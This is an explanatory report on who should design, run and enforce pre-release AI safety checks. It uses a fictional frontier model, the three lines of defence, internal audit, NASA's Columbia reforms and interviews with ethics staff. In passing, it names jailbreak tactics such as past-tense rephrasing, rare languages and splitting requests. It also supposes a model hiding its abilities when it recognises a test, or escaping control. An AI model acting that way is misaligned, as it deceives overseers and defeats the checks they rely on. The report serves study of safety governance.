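# Who Should Set and Enforce Safety Checks Before an AI Release: Data Scientists, Governance Teams and Industry Bodies

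## Pre-release safety checks and the people who could own them

A pre-release safety check is any test, review or sign-off that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must pass before people outside the team that built it can use it. Some checks test the system itself, such as whether a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a weapon, or whether a credit-scoring model rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another. Other checks cover documentation and approval, such as a written report of the test results, a lawyer's review or a manager's signature.

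Somebody has to decide what these checks are, carry them out, and hold the system back if it fails. This work could go to the data scientists who build the system (here including machine-learning engineers and researchers), governance specialists, executives, the company's board, or a body that several companies form together. The people who understand a system best have usually spent months on it and want it launched, while colleagues with no stake in the launch may be unable to interpret the test results.

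### One model from training to launch

Suppose a company is about to finish training a large language model called Larch and hopes to sell access to it in two months. Larch is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. The example is fictional, but the steps below follow documents that real developers and their advisers have published.

Like several real developers, Larch's developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how specific such a policy can be. One of its risk tiers covers any model that can solve, half the time, offensive hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before launching such a model,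 a developer must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and do its best to train and filter the model against harmful output. Larch's developer adopted the same threshold a year ago, before Larch existed, as its first decision about the model's safety. It could still change the threshold after seeing Larch's score, but the policy is published, so somebody would notice.

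Next come the capability tests. Testers want to know the worst that Larch could do, so they work on a version without safeguards. A model that refuses a question about viruses may still know the answer, and a determined user might get it out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, describes three common kinds of test in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*:

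- In a relative capability assessment, testers compare the new model on standard benchmarks with an older one that the developer already considers safe. This takes days.
- In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that stops most would-be attackers, such as laboratory technique, and testers find out whether the model can supply it. This takes anywhere from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early findings look bad.
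- In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps. These studies cost so much that a developer may not be able to run one for every model.

Larch outscores every older model, so comparison alone cannot clear it. It then passes the eight-hour hacking line.

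Engineers respond by training Larch to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs. The testers then start again on the protected version. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls this stage "safeguard evaluation". Much of it is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful behaviour. They put a forbidden request into the past tense, translate it into a language that was rare in the training data, or break it into innocent-looking pieces. If the engineers later retrain the model or give it a new tool, the testers have to repeat the evaluation.

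Red-teaming can find vulnerabilities, but it can't prove that none remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the research, warns that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Someone must therefore decide when the team has looked long enough. For models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, METR suggests thousands of hours of attacks without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards whatever the request.

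Most developers then publish a system card, which describes how they trained and tested the model and what its limits are. Under METR's template, the developer also explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, with what margin for error, what conditions would make that argument fail, and how the company decided to proceed. A safety case is a more formal version of this explanation, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

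The last step is the release decision, in which the company can launch, delay, restrict or cancel. Restriction is common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products with identical model weights, one for the general public and one with looser safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI likewise planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to a group of testers first. Larch's makers block its hacking abilities for the public but make them available to a list of security firms.

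Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. Early testing also matters because some dangers arise before release. Someone could steal a partly trained model, and a sufficiently autonomous model could misbehave inside the company.

### The five jobs

In the story of Larch, "the company" did everything. Underneath that phrase are five jobs, and different people can hold them.

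| Job | What the holder does | In Larch's case |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Decides which dangers to test for and what result counts as failure | Adopts the eight-hour hacking line |
| Running the test | Puts the system through its tests and reports what happened | Sets the hacking challenges and attacks the safeguards |
| Judging the result | Compares the findings with the standard and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Finds Larch too dangerous for open access, acceptable with the abilities blocked |
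| Blocking the release | Makes sure a system that fails does not go out | Refuses a sales team that wants the full version on the open market |
| Checking the checkers | Examines whether the other four jobs were done properly | Asks whether the tests were sound and whether anyone overrode them |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) similarly treats setting risk criteria, analysing risk, deciding whether to accept it and deciding on deployment as distinct steps. The difference between judging a model's safety and blocking its release is easy to overlook. A tester may correctly conclude that a model is unsafe but have no power to keep it off the market.

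The five don't all have to be inside the company, either. Ziosi and colleagues note that a regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation. Frontier AI developers have mostly set their own thresholds.

At the other extreme, one person can hold the lot. The data scientist at a small start-up may choose the metric, run the test, decide that the score is good enough and put the model online, and nobody looks at it afterwards. METR's template spreads the work much more widely. The head of research or of product owns the risk. A chief risk officer with no responsibility for the product supports and monitors the process. Internal audit, a unit that checks whether controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks, gives assurance, and a committee of the board oversees the whole. (The arrangement resembles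 the three lines of defence, a scheme that separates those who run a risk, those who challenge them and those who audit both.)

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers keep their testers separate from the teams that build the models, and some may also separate the testers from whoever makes the final decision. This separation lets technical staff report bad news without direct pressure from the project. The Forum also warns that if responsibility is spread too thinly across teams, nobody may answer for the outcome. To prevent this, it proposes a designated decision-maker who has the authority to approve or block the release and who formally accepts any remaining risk.

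Some of these jobs are safer to combine than others. Testers can help to write the standard with fairly little harm, since they know what a test can measure, provided they do so before the results come in. Whoever audits the checks, however, should have no other role in them, because that would defeat the purpose of the audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists release gates, safety committees, escalation and board oversight among the things that internal auditors could examine, and an auditor who had helped to run a release gate would be examining their own work. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) applied the same rule to outside firms, saying that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit it. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue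 that auditors should come from outside the company and have deep access to confidential information, because firms "grading their own homework" have a mixed record in other industries.

### The candidates

**Data scientists** who build a system know where its training data was thin and how to phrase a prompt to bring out a hidden ability. The obvious objection is that they would be judging their own work, often with a launch date approaching. At a frontier developer, though, the testers are largely data scientists too, working in a separate team. The objection to builders checking themselves therefore doesn't settle whether technical people should do the checking.

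**Governance teams** write rules for AI work, review it and keep the records. They do not build the product under review, which gives them some distance from it. Because they see many projects, they can recognise a legal or ethical problem that one engineering team would meet only once. But they depend on the builders for facts. Most legal, ethics and compliance staff are not data scientists, according to an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, by the head of data privacy and product compliance at the software firm Collibra. They typically cannot judge the quality of the training data or the accuracy of the model for themselves. They may also lack the rank to stop a release.

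**Executives and release committees** do have the rank. A release committee is a group of senior staff who decide on launches together, and some frontier developers have named one. But the same people are responsible for revenue, and delaying a launch for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival. The Frontier Model Forum lists "the standing to balance competing organizational priorities" among the usual attributes of a decision-maker. This standing helps qualify them to decide, but it also means they must weigh safety against other priorities.

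**Boards** of directors can overrule or replace executives, and internal auditors can report to them directly. But directors meet only occasionally, rely on what management tells them, and could rarely interpret a red-teaming log. They are probably better suited to ensuring the checks happen than to deciding each launch.

**Industry bodies**, unlike a single company, can ask the same of every member, so that careful companies are not put at a disadvantage. They can also pool knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts from the Forum's member firms. But companies that form or fund such a body have little reason to give it power over their own launches. The Forum says developers "may adapt" its advice on organising tests to their circumstances, so the advice cannot block a release.

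Governments and outside auditors can take on some of the work as well, most naturally writing the standard and checking the checkers.

### Frontier developers and ordinary companies

Who should do each job depends a good deal on the kind of company. A handful of frontier developers build general-purpose models, and many of the harms they test for are severe and have little or no precedent, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its makers' control. These developers can afford whole teams of testers, but they lack a settled standard to test against because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, most AI risk-management standards were meant for narrower systems and largely predate frontier models.

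Far more companies build or adapt smaller systems for a single purpose, such as ranking job applicants, pricing loans or flagging suspicious medical scans. The typical harm there is a wrong or unfair decision about one person, which the system may repeat thousands of times. The checks cover accuracy, differences between groups, lawful use of personal data, and security. Collibra's privacy head described the company's process in the IAPP article, while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. A manager who wants to use AI must first explain the purpose, the data, the model and the output. Lawyers then consider legality and basic rights, the data office asks who needs access and for how long, and the security team looks at how someone might compromise the model. Human resources joins in if the system affects employees or recruitment. The analytics team may obtain the data and start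 to build only after this group approves, so an important check comes before there is a model to test.

A firm like this may have no separate testing team, and people there often disagree about who should make the final decision. The practitioners in IT Brew's *Who owns AI governance (and is it IT)?* agreed that responsibility should be shared, but not on whether one person should have final authority. Nathan Olson of the advisory firm Baker Tilly would leave ownership with the group, while Rohan Sen of PwC prefers a single officer, perhaps the chief risk or compliance officer, who can "break ties" after everyone has spoken.

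The two settings also overlap in some products. A hospital that adapts a frontier model for its patients relies on the developer's tests but usually cannot see them in full, because developers keep much about their training data and internal evaluations private. The developer cannot foresee everything a hospital might do with the model. Each has to run checks that the other cannot, so each of the five jobs needs an owner at both organizations.

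### Why the evidence comes in several kinds

Nobody can run a controlled experiment to settle whether data scientists or a committee should be in charge of the checks. Many companies would have to release the same model, half under each arrangement, so that the harms could be compared. Even then, the worst harms would be too rare to count, and companies disclose little about their launches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice, partly because so few incidents are publicly recorded.

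Researchers therefore study the question in several ways. Organisational theory explains why builders might judge their own work leniently, but doesn't measure how often they do. Interviews reveal pressures that would not appear in any official document, but only from the small number of people who agreed to talk. Experiments can isolate a cause, though usually on a task much simpler than a real launch. Surveys show how common an arrangement is, provided that respondents describe their companies accurately. Scorecards compare companies' promises with what outsiders can see of their conduct.

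Company documents and legal texts best show who has the formal power to stop a release, though that power may go unused for years. Case reports come closest to showing what people do when a model fails a test near a deadline, but they over-represent disasters because checks that work are seldom reported. The history of industry bodies, in AI and elsewhere, shows whether companies will commit to a common rule and keep to it. Fields such as aviation and nuclear power have the longest records, with decades of accidents to learn from, but an aircraft changes far less between inspections than an AI model can between updates.

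## Organisational theory: separating those who build from those who check

A trader who earns a bonus on profits is a poor judge of whether the bank is taking too much risk. Many banks therefore use the three lines of defence, in which risk managers challenge the traders and internal auditors check on both. The scheme became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it.

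Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed that AI developers adopt it too. They have much the same problem, because their engineers work towards a launch date as traders work towards a bonus.

### Three lines inside an AI company

Schuett would fill the lines with these people:

| Line | Staff | Task | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief scientific or chief technology officer | Build the system and manage its risks | The board, on the level of risk and the results of safety measures |
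| Second | Risk, legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process | Advise the builders, supply skills they lack and challenge their work | The chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Third | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive | Check the work of everyone above | The board's audit committee |

The builders own the risk, so at Larch's developer the research lead in charge of the model and one executive higher up would be responsible for its dangers. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's responsibility among several people, because that dilutes it. Risk staff can draft the testing policy, lend an expert and object to a sloppy test, but the research lead must still manage the danger. Lawyers count as first line if they have the power to decide and as second line if they only write opinions.

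Schuett thinks companies should probably avoid using their AI safety, ethics, policy or governance teams as the second line, because these teams rarely see risk management as their job. Schuett would also rather widen the duties of an existing risk department than create a new one for AI alone, because a separate department could leave people unsure who is responsible. However, existing risk departments mostly worry about lawsuits and reputation, and they would have to learn a lot before they could challenge an engineer about a jailbreak.

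Schuett hopes that a clear division of labour would expose gaps in coverage. Sometimes nobody owns a risk, especially one spread across many products. Sometimes two teams each assume that the other is handling it. For example, Larch's testers might leave the risk of model theft to the security team, while the security team waits for the testers to tell them how dangerous a theft would be. A risk can also have a clear owner who lacks the time, information or skill to deal with it. Any of these gaps may lead the company to underestimate the total risk and release an unsafe system.

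It is unclear how often this happens. A public database of AI incidents contains many moderate and severe cases. Schuett finds it plausible that gaps in coverage contributed to some of them, but concedes that no public data confirm this. Schuett also accepts several criticisms from banking. Companies have tended to reward the first line for profit over caution. Risk staff can grow too close to the people they are supposed to challenge, or know too little to challenge them. They may also not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Extra layers also take time and money.

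### The case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023, updated 2024), Schuett made a separate case for the third line, internal audit. Large technology companies already had internal auditors, but they often neglected AI's risks to society. From public information, Schuett concluded that no frontier developer seemed to have the kind of internal audit function the paper describes.

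The argument starts with the board's reliance on executives, who may tell directors what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can report the size of a risk, and a chief audit executive, who does not answer to management, can tell the board how far to trust that report.

If the chief risk officer assured Larch's board that the model's hacking abilities were under control, internal auditors would ask how anyone knew. The testers may never have looked for certain abilities, or their laboratory challenges may be a poor guide to real attacks. The engineers who tested the model during training may also have built it, and may have played down a worrying score without meaning to. The model may also have recognised the test and hidden what it could do.

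Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Some frameworks commit the developer to pause if its safeguards fall short. A pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Staff may also follow the wording of the policy while ignoring its purpose. Auditors can sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents. They could also receive complaints from employees who fear retaliation, and report those complaints to the board.

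Schuett answers three objections, one of which is that internal audit could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released its GPT-4 model, and internal auditors might well have found flaws that added weeks or months. Schuett replies that haste can be expensive too, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This reply is not very strong. A botched demonstration hurts the company immediately, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly be outsiders, so self-interest gives a developer less reason to wait.

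Another objection is that senior managers will find informal ways to influence the auditors. Schuett agrees that they often do, and recommends adding outside auditors and independent red teams. Schuett thinks outside auditors couldn't simply replace the internal ones, because they may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and they usually examine the company at only one point in time.

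The last objection is that the auditors may not be good enough, because few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing, which is sensible but slow. Schuett also does not expect every developer to volunteer, and concludes that frontier AI will eventually need regulation, which could make internal audit compulsory.

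### Where the checkers sit

A company must decide where its checkers work from day to day, as well as whom they report to. It can embed them in each product team, gather them in one central team, or place them with the product teams while a central office pays and manages them. Research on AI companies offers little help in choosing, but NASA has tried several arrangements, and investigators have examined the results in detail.

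The most thorough investigation followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organisation and culture as much as the foam.

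Checkers embedded in a product team hear about problems early and understand the product, but they also depend on the team they are checking. The space shuttle programme funded much of its own safety staff, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this undermined their independence. Government auditors had made the same complaint in 1990. According to a list of the board's findings published by NASA, safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam strike but were passive, so they gave engineers no channel for their doubts. An embedded tester at an AI company could be in the same position if the head of the product controls the tester's budget and promotion.

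**One central team** has its own budget, can apply the same standard to every product, and can notice when two products have the same fault. But it learns about each product second-hand. Interviewees in Enterprise Risk (2020), a magazine for risk managers, described an imbalance of knowledge between the people taking risks and the people overseeing them. A central team may also delay releases when several products are due at once.

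**A mixed arrangement** tries to give checkers the knowledge that comes from being embedded in a team without making them dependent on that team. The Columbia board recommended something close to this when it said that NASA headquarters should have direct authority over the shuttle programme's entire safety organisation, with independent resources. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which the board admired, regularly moves key headquarters staff into field posts so that they stay familiar with operations.

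Mixed arrangements can be confusing, however. *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that financial firms can easily place a trader or an internal auditor in the scheme but struggle to place specialist risk managers who sit with a business team. At an AI company, a safety engineer who helps to design a safeguard and then reviews it would be equally hard to place. The company would have to assign the review to somebody else.

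Wherever checkers sit, they need a way to reach the person who decides. The engineers who analysed the foam strike on the shuttle Columbia had the right expertise, but the board found that they had a vague remit and little direct connection to the managers running the mission. Their request for photographs of the shuttle in orbit went through the wrong channel, and managers treated it as a wish rather than an operational need.

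### A safety authority with a veto

All of the arrangements so far allow the person in charge of the product to hear a warning and launch anyway. The Columbia board wanted to take some of that power away. Its recommendation, which NASA reproduces in full, was an independent technical authority with these features:

- It would set the technical standards for the shuttle and be the only body that could grant an exception to them.
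- It would decide which events counted as abnormal, so that the programme could not redefine a recurring fault as routine.
- It would independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch.
- Its money would come directly from headquarters, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget.

Warwick of FlightGlobal quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board that investigated the Columbia accident, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Before the accident, foam had come loose on most flights for which NASA had suitable pictures. Managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem, and they required engineers to prove that the strike on Columbia was dangerous. An authority with the power to verify readiness could instead require the programme to prove that the shuttle was safe.

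Applied to Larch, the recommendation would give a technical authority control of the eight-hour hacking line. The head of product could not raise the line after seeing the model's score or grant an exception for an important customer. The authority's staff would need enough technical skill to examine the tests themselves, and their pay could not depend on the launch.

The board had some encouraging precedents. The Navy's nuclear programme, in which a technical authority is responsible for safety, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force, had helped to achieve a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures do not isolate the effect of independence, because the Navy also trains its staff continually and encourages dissent, and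 military and commercial rockets may differ in ways unrelated to who approves the launch.

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, simulated the shuttle programme and found considerably lower risk when an independent safety authority worked well. But they modelled the authority by assuming better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety staff, so the lower risk partly follows from those assumptions. Their list of ways an authority could fail is more informative: it could approve something unsafe, block safe plans and lose support, take too long, or make good decisions that never affect the design. An AI developer should probably worry about all four. For example, executives who see a safety officer hold up harmless releases will be tempted to abolish the post.

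The same researchers found that risk could rise unnoticed while a programme looked successful. Accidents may take years to follow a cut in safety work, so the cut seems harmless at first. A veto unused for three years may likewise look like a waste of money, even if the threat of it has kept standards up.

NASA created a technical authority by first giving individual experts the power to set and waive requirements, and later moved that power into its existing engineering organisations. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three authorities, for engineering, safety and health. In *The Role of Governance*, a column from his time as head of NASA, Griffin (2013) explains that the programme and the technical staff had separate chains of command that met only at the top.

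A dispute over a shuttle mission in 2006 tested the arrangement. Programme managers decided to launch, but technical authorities objected because they feared that more foam would break off the tank. Lower levels could not agree, so the decision went to Griffin, the head of the agency. The shuttle flew that July and returned safely, which doesn't prove that the objectors had misjudged the risk. Their objection forced Griffin to confront the problem, but it did not give them the power to block the launch. An AI company that adopts this design has to decide whether its safety officer can veto a release or only appeal to the chief executive. If the chief executive can overrule the safety officer, the chief executive still makes the release decision, but will find it harder to claim ignorance afterwards.

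Reorganisation also left some of NASA's habits in place. *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005) reports that in August 2005, seven of the 26 members of the panel overseeing the shuttle's return to flight complained of persistent cultural problems and poor leadership. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, the seven (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) warned that NASA's progress looked better when judged one reform at a time than as a whole.

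### Blurred ownership and box-ticking

Critics of the three lines argue that the scheme can make a company less safe. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, ask whether it gives a false sense of security, and report the argument that spreading responsibility for risk reduces accountability. For example, a product manager may take a chance, expecting the risk department to catch any mistake, while the risk department relies on internal audit to catch it. In 2013, a UK parliamentary commission on banking attacked the scheme as box-ticking.

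Fieldwork suggests that this blurring happens in practice. Zhivitskaya (2015), in *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, drew on dozens of interviews and 17 weeks inside financial firms in London, and found that people interpreted the lines differently, which left the boundaries unclear. Some interviewees in Enterprise Risk said the first line didn't really think of itself as a line of defence.

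Defenders of the three lines blame poor results on institutions adopting the scheme half-heartedly, as Daisley, McGuire and colleagues do in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, written for the consultancy Oliver Wyman. That may be true of many banks, but it is too convenient as a general defence, because it could explain away any failure. Needing unusual commitment to work would also be a weakness in the scheme's design.

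The internal auditors' own association, the IIA, has a better reply. *Evolution reassessing our lines of defence* accepts that the scheme may start arguments about who is responsible for what, but considers them potentially healthy. It is better for Larch's testers and security team to argue over model theft in March than to discover in June that neither had dealt with it. But the argument has to end with a named person accepting the remaining risk. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal for a designated decision-maker would help, because it would be clear who that person was however many advisers and auditors were added.

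Blurred ownership can also arise without three lines. In Columbia's case, no mission manager appeared to "own" the work of the engineers studying the foam strike, even though the shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety. Merging the builders and the checkers would therefore remove one source of confusion, but it would not guarantee accountability and would bring back the conflict of interest.

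Hardly anyone has studied which effect is larger. Davies and Zhivitskaya call the effectiveness of the three lines "untested", and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether they reduce risk in any industry. The evidence for internal audit on its own is a little better. In one German survey of 37 chief audit executives, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but their perceptions may not reflect a real decline. There is even less evidence for AI, and theory alone cannot establish that any of these designs has made an AI release safer.

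### When every line relies on the same test

The case for several lines of defence assumes that one will catch what another has missed. How often that happens depends on whether they miss the same things, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

Suppose Larch's developer has three checks, one for each line, and each misses 20% of serious faults. If the misses are independent, a fault that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. All three checks would then miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of serious faults, so eight in every 1,000 would reach the public.

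Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from one shared blind spot, so 100 of the 1,000 serious faults pass all three checks. Each check still misses 200 faults in total, so it misses another 100 of the remaining 900, or one in nine. About 900 × (1/9)³ = 1.2 of those pass all three checks. In total, about 101 faults, or 10.1%, reach the public, which is more than twelve times as many as before.

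A fourth check with the same blind spot would barely help, because it would miss the same 100 faults. Replacing one of the three with a check that works differently would help much more. Even if the new check also missed 20% of faults, as long as its misses were independent of the others, it would catch 80 of the 100 in the blind spot, and only about 22 faults in 1,000 would get through.

Separate reporting lines do not by themselves make the teams' misses independent. At Larch's developer, the testers might run the hacking challenges, the risk staff compare the score with the eight-hour line, and the internal auditors confirm that everybody followed the procedure. All three would rely on the same challenges. If those challenges leave out the kind of attack that Larch is best at, the auditors could approve a dangerous model even if they were entirely free of management's influence.

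Something similar happened with Columbia. Engineers estimated the damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles with a computer model called Crater, which they used well outside the range of tests that supported it. They relied mainly on judgement for the leading edge of the wing, where the foam had struck. Their briefings to two higher groups did not address damage to the leading edge, and according to the findings listed by NASA, managers in neither group asked about it. More reviewers would have helped little if they had read the same briefings.

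An AI developer can reduce this danger by giving its checkers tests of their own. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could commission an outside red team to look for weaknesses in the company's security, and notes that a separate team might test a model before release with prompts its developers have never seen. Both would cost more than adding another sign-off, and the checkers would need direct access to the model as well as the builders' report.

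## Interviews and experiments with data scientists and ethics staff

In six studies published between 2018 and 2023, researchers spoke to about 170 people who build AI products or try to make them fairer and safer. Many worked for large companies in the United States. The conversations were mainly about fairness, which here means whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others, so they are a better guide to the checks on a hiring tool than to those on a frontier model like Larch. Still, some of the pressures participants described, such as a launch date that leaves no time for a test, could arise at any developer.

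In experiments, other researchers gave engineers a code of ethics, a reminder, better data or a new tool, and measured what the engineers did with it.

### Checks done in spare time

Employees have often checked AI products for unfairness without anyone asking them to. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to find out how common the interviewees' problems were. Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it on their own time. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said it gave fairness none at all.

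The resulting checks were patchy. Teams looked for security risks in advance, but they often discovered unfairness only when customers complained or the press reported it. One software engineer expected to hear about a problem when "someone raises hell online". Testing with users beforehand did not always help, and about half of the survey respondents said their teams often found serious problems only after launch. Of those whose teams had never found a fairness problem, 80% suspected they might have missed some.

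For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, 11 of whom were volunteering time on responsible AI outside their official jobs. Some volunteers had trouble explaining this work in their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

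*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. A machine-learning engineer at a small start-up wrote an introduction to fairness in their spare time, and the company made it standard material for new employees. Keeping it up to date sometimes took several major revisions within a week, but managers usually overlooked such work. Elsewhere, when a designer scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer last time. A team that thinks one workshop settles the question is unlikely to repeat its tests when the model changes.

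Relying on volunteers also means that a product gets a fairness check only if someone on the team happens to care about fairness and has time to do one, and the checks may stop when that person moves on.

### Launch dates and targets

Staff with an official ethics role have more time for checks, but this work still competes with the launch schedule. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Co-workers were generally friendly and said they wanted to help, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Senior managers set these dates, product managers controlled the time and money, and promotions could depend on meeting the deadline. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody's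 launch.

Product teams often made this worse by asking for advice only after they had trained a model, shortly before they planned to release it. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage. This supports early approval of the kind Collibra requires. However, an early review can't replace a late one, because teams can't test a model until they have built it.

Companies also steer their teams with numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics work rarely counts towards them. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that harm linked to the platform would cost the company more than slowing the platform down, and never saw evidence that strong. NASA's managers placed a similar burden of proof on the engineers who worried about the foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia.

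Some practitioners respond by creating their own targets. A product manager in the study by Deng and colleagues scored models from 1 to 10, with low marks for any that came without a fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Scores made engineers pay attention, but several participants worried that numbers leave out much of what matters about fairness. When ethics workers recommended fairness tests, engineers would ask what score counted as a pass, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Without a pass mark, teams can use a test to question a launch but not to decide whether it should go ahead.

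### Responsibility without authority

In corporate jargon, someone who "owns" a project is responsible for it, often across several departments. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (*Owning Ethics*, 2019) apply the word to people in charge of ethics at technology companies. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. The interviewees struggled to say where in the hierarchy an ethics owner belonged. The job overlapped with areas including law, policy, research, product design and content moderation. It was also unclear whether an ethics owner should report to a technical executive or to someone like the chief executive or the top lawyer.

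Ethics staff could seldom give orders, wherever they sat in the organisation. Those who spoke to Ali and colleagues relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help product teams make something better. Another found out who had the most influence in a team before presenting any results to it. These tactics sometimes worked, but a problem could just as easily go unaddressed because of office politics. Ethics workers sometimes gave up on indifferent or hostile teams, which may have been the ones that most needed checking.

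Objecting could also be dangerous for the objector. An interviewee the researchers call Dave had started the ethics work at one company and then left. Dave expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem close to a launch and had to act as a whistleblower without protection. Dave said that ethics workers were often too junior to decide whether to cancel a product, yet they had to deliver the bad news. Many participants thought this pressure fell hardest on people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often also the most committed to the work.

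Outside auditors have a similar problem. In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

Rakova and colleagues asked 13 small groups at a machine-learning conference a question related to what would give these people more power. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, to have a veto over AI systems that no other consideration could override. This goes further than NASA's reforms, under which the head of the agency could still overrule the technical authorities. The participants were a self-selected group with an interest in responsible AI, and they did not have to run a company under the veto they proposed. If many people hold a veto, harmless releases may be held up, which was one of the dangers that Dulac and colleagues foresaw for a safety authority at NASA.

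A few of Ali's interviewees described a more modest process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of each project and a committee had to review and approve any use that the assessment marked as sensitive. Most who had this process liked it. It lets an ethics worker refer a dangerous product to the committee instead of having to persuade the product's manager.

But a committee can also blur responsibility, as critics say the three lines of defence do. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes shared responsibility in its framework of conditions under which nobody can be held to account for an AI system.

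### Taking the builders' word for it

The interviews also show that governance staff depend on builders for facts. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that some product teams tried to hand them all the fairness work, even though only the product team understood the model. Metcalf and colleagues report that engineers at other companies sometimes decided whether a possible harm was technically realistic, which left them free to dismiss it.

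Hiring more technical people for governance would help but would not be enough. Most of Metcalf's interviewees already had strong backgrounds in computer science. An ethics worker with a doctorate in machine learning still needs access to the model, suitable data and time to run a test. Money for these was often short. When a company had set none aside for a new dataset or a fairness evaluation, ethics workers sometimes asked the product team to pay from the project's budget. The Columbia board had criticised a similar arrangement at NASA.

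The people who build models also miss problems. A software engineer told Deng and colleagues that technical coworkers tended to test a model's output without thinking about how it would affect real customers. Designers and product managers often understood the customers better but did not know how to turn their concerns into a test. In the earlier study by Holstein and colleagues, customers complained that an image-captioning system kept misidentifying celebrities from certain countries. The team could not choose photographs to fix the problem because nobody on it knew what those celebrities looked like.

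One product manager turned some regular staff meetings into joint evaluations. The whole team looked at how often the model wrongly accepted or rejected a case, and what each kind of error would mean in use. Product staff then set the fairness requirement, and engineers worked out how to meet it. This is a sensible way to divide the writing of a standard, since each group supplies what the other lacks. But the team is still judging its own product, so somebody else would have to enforce the standard.

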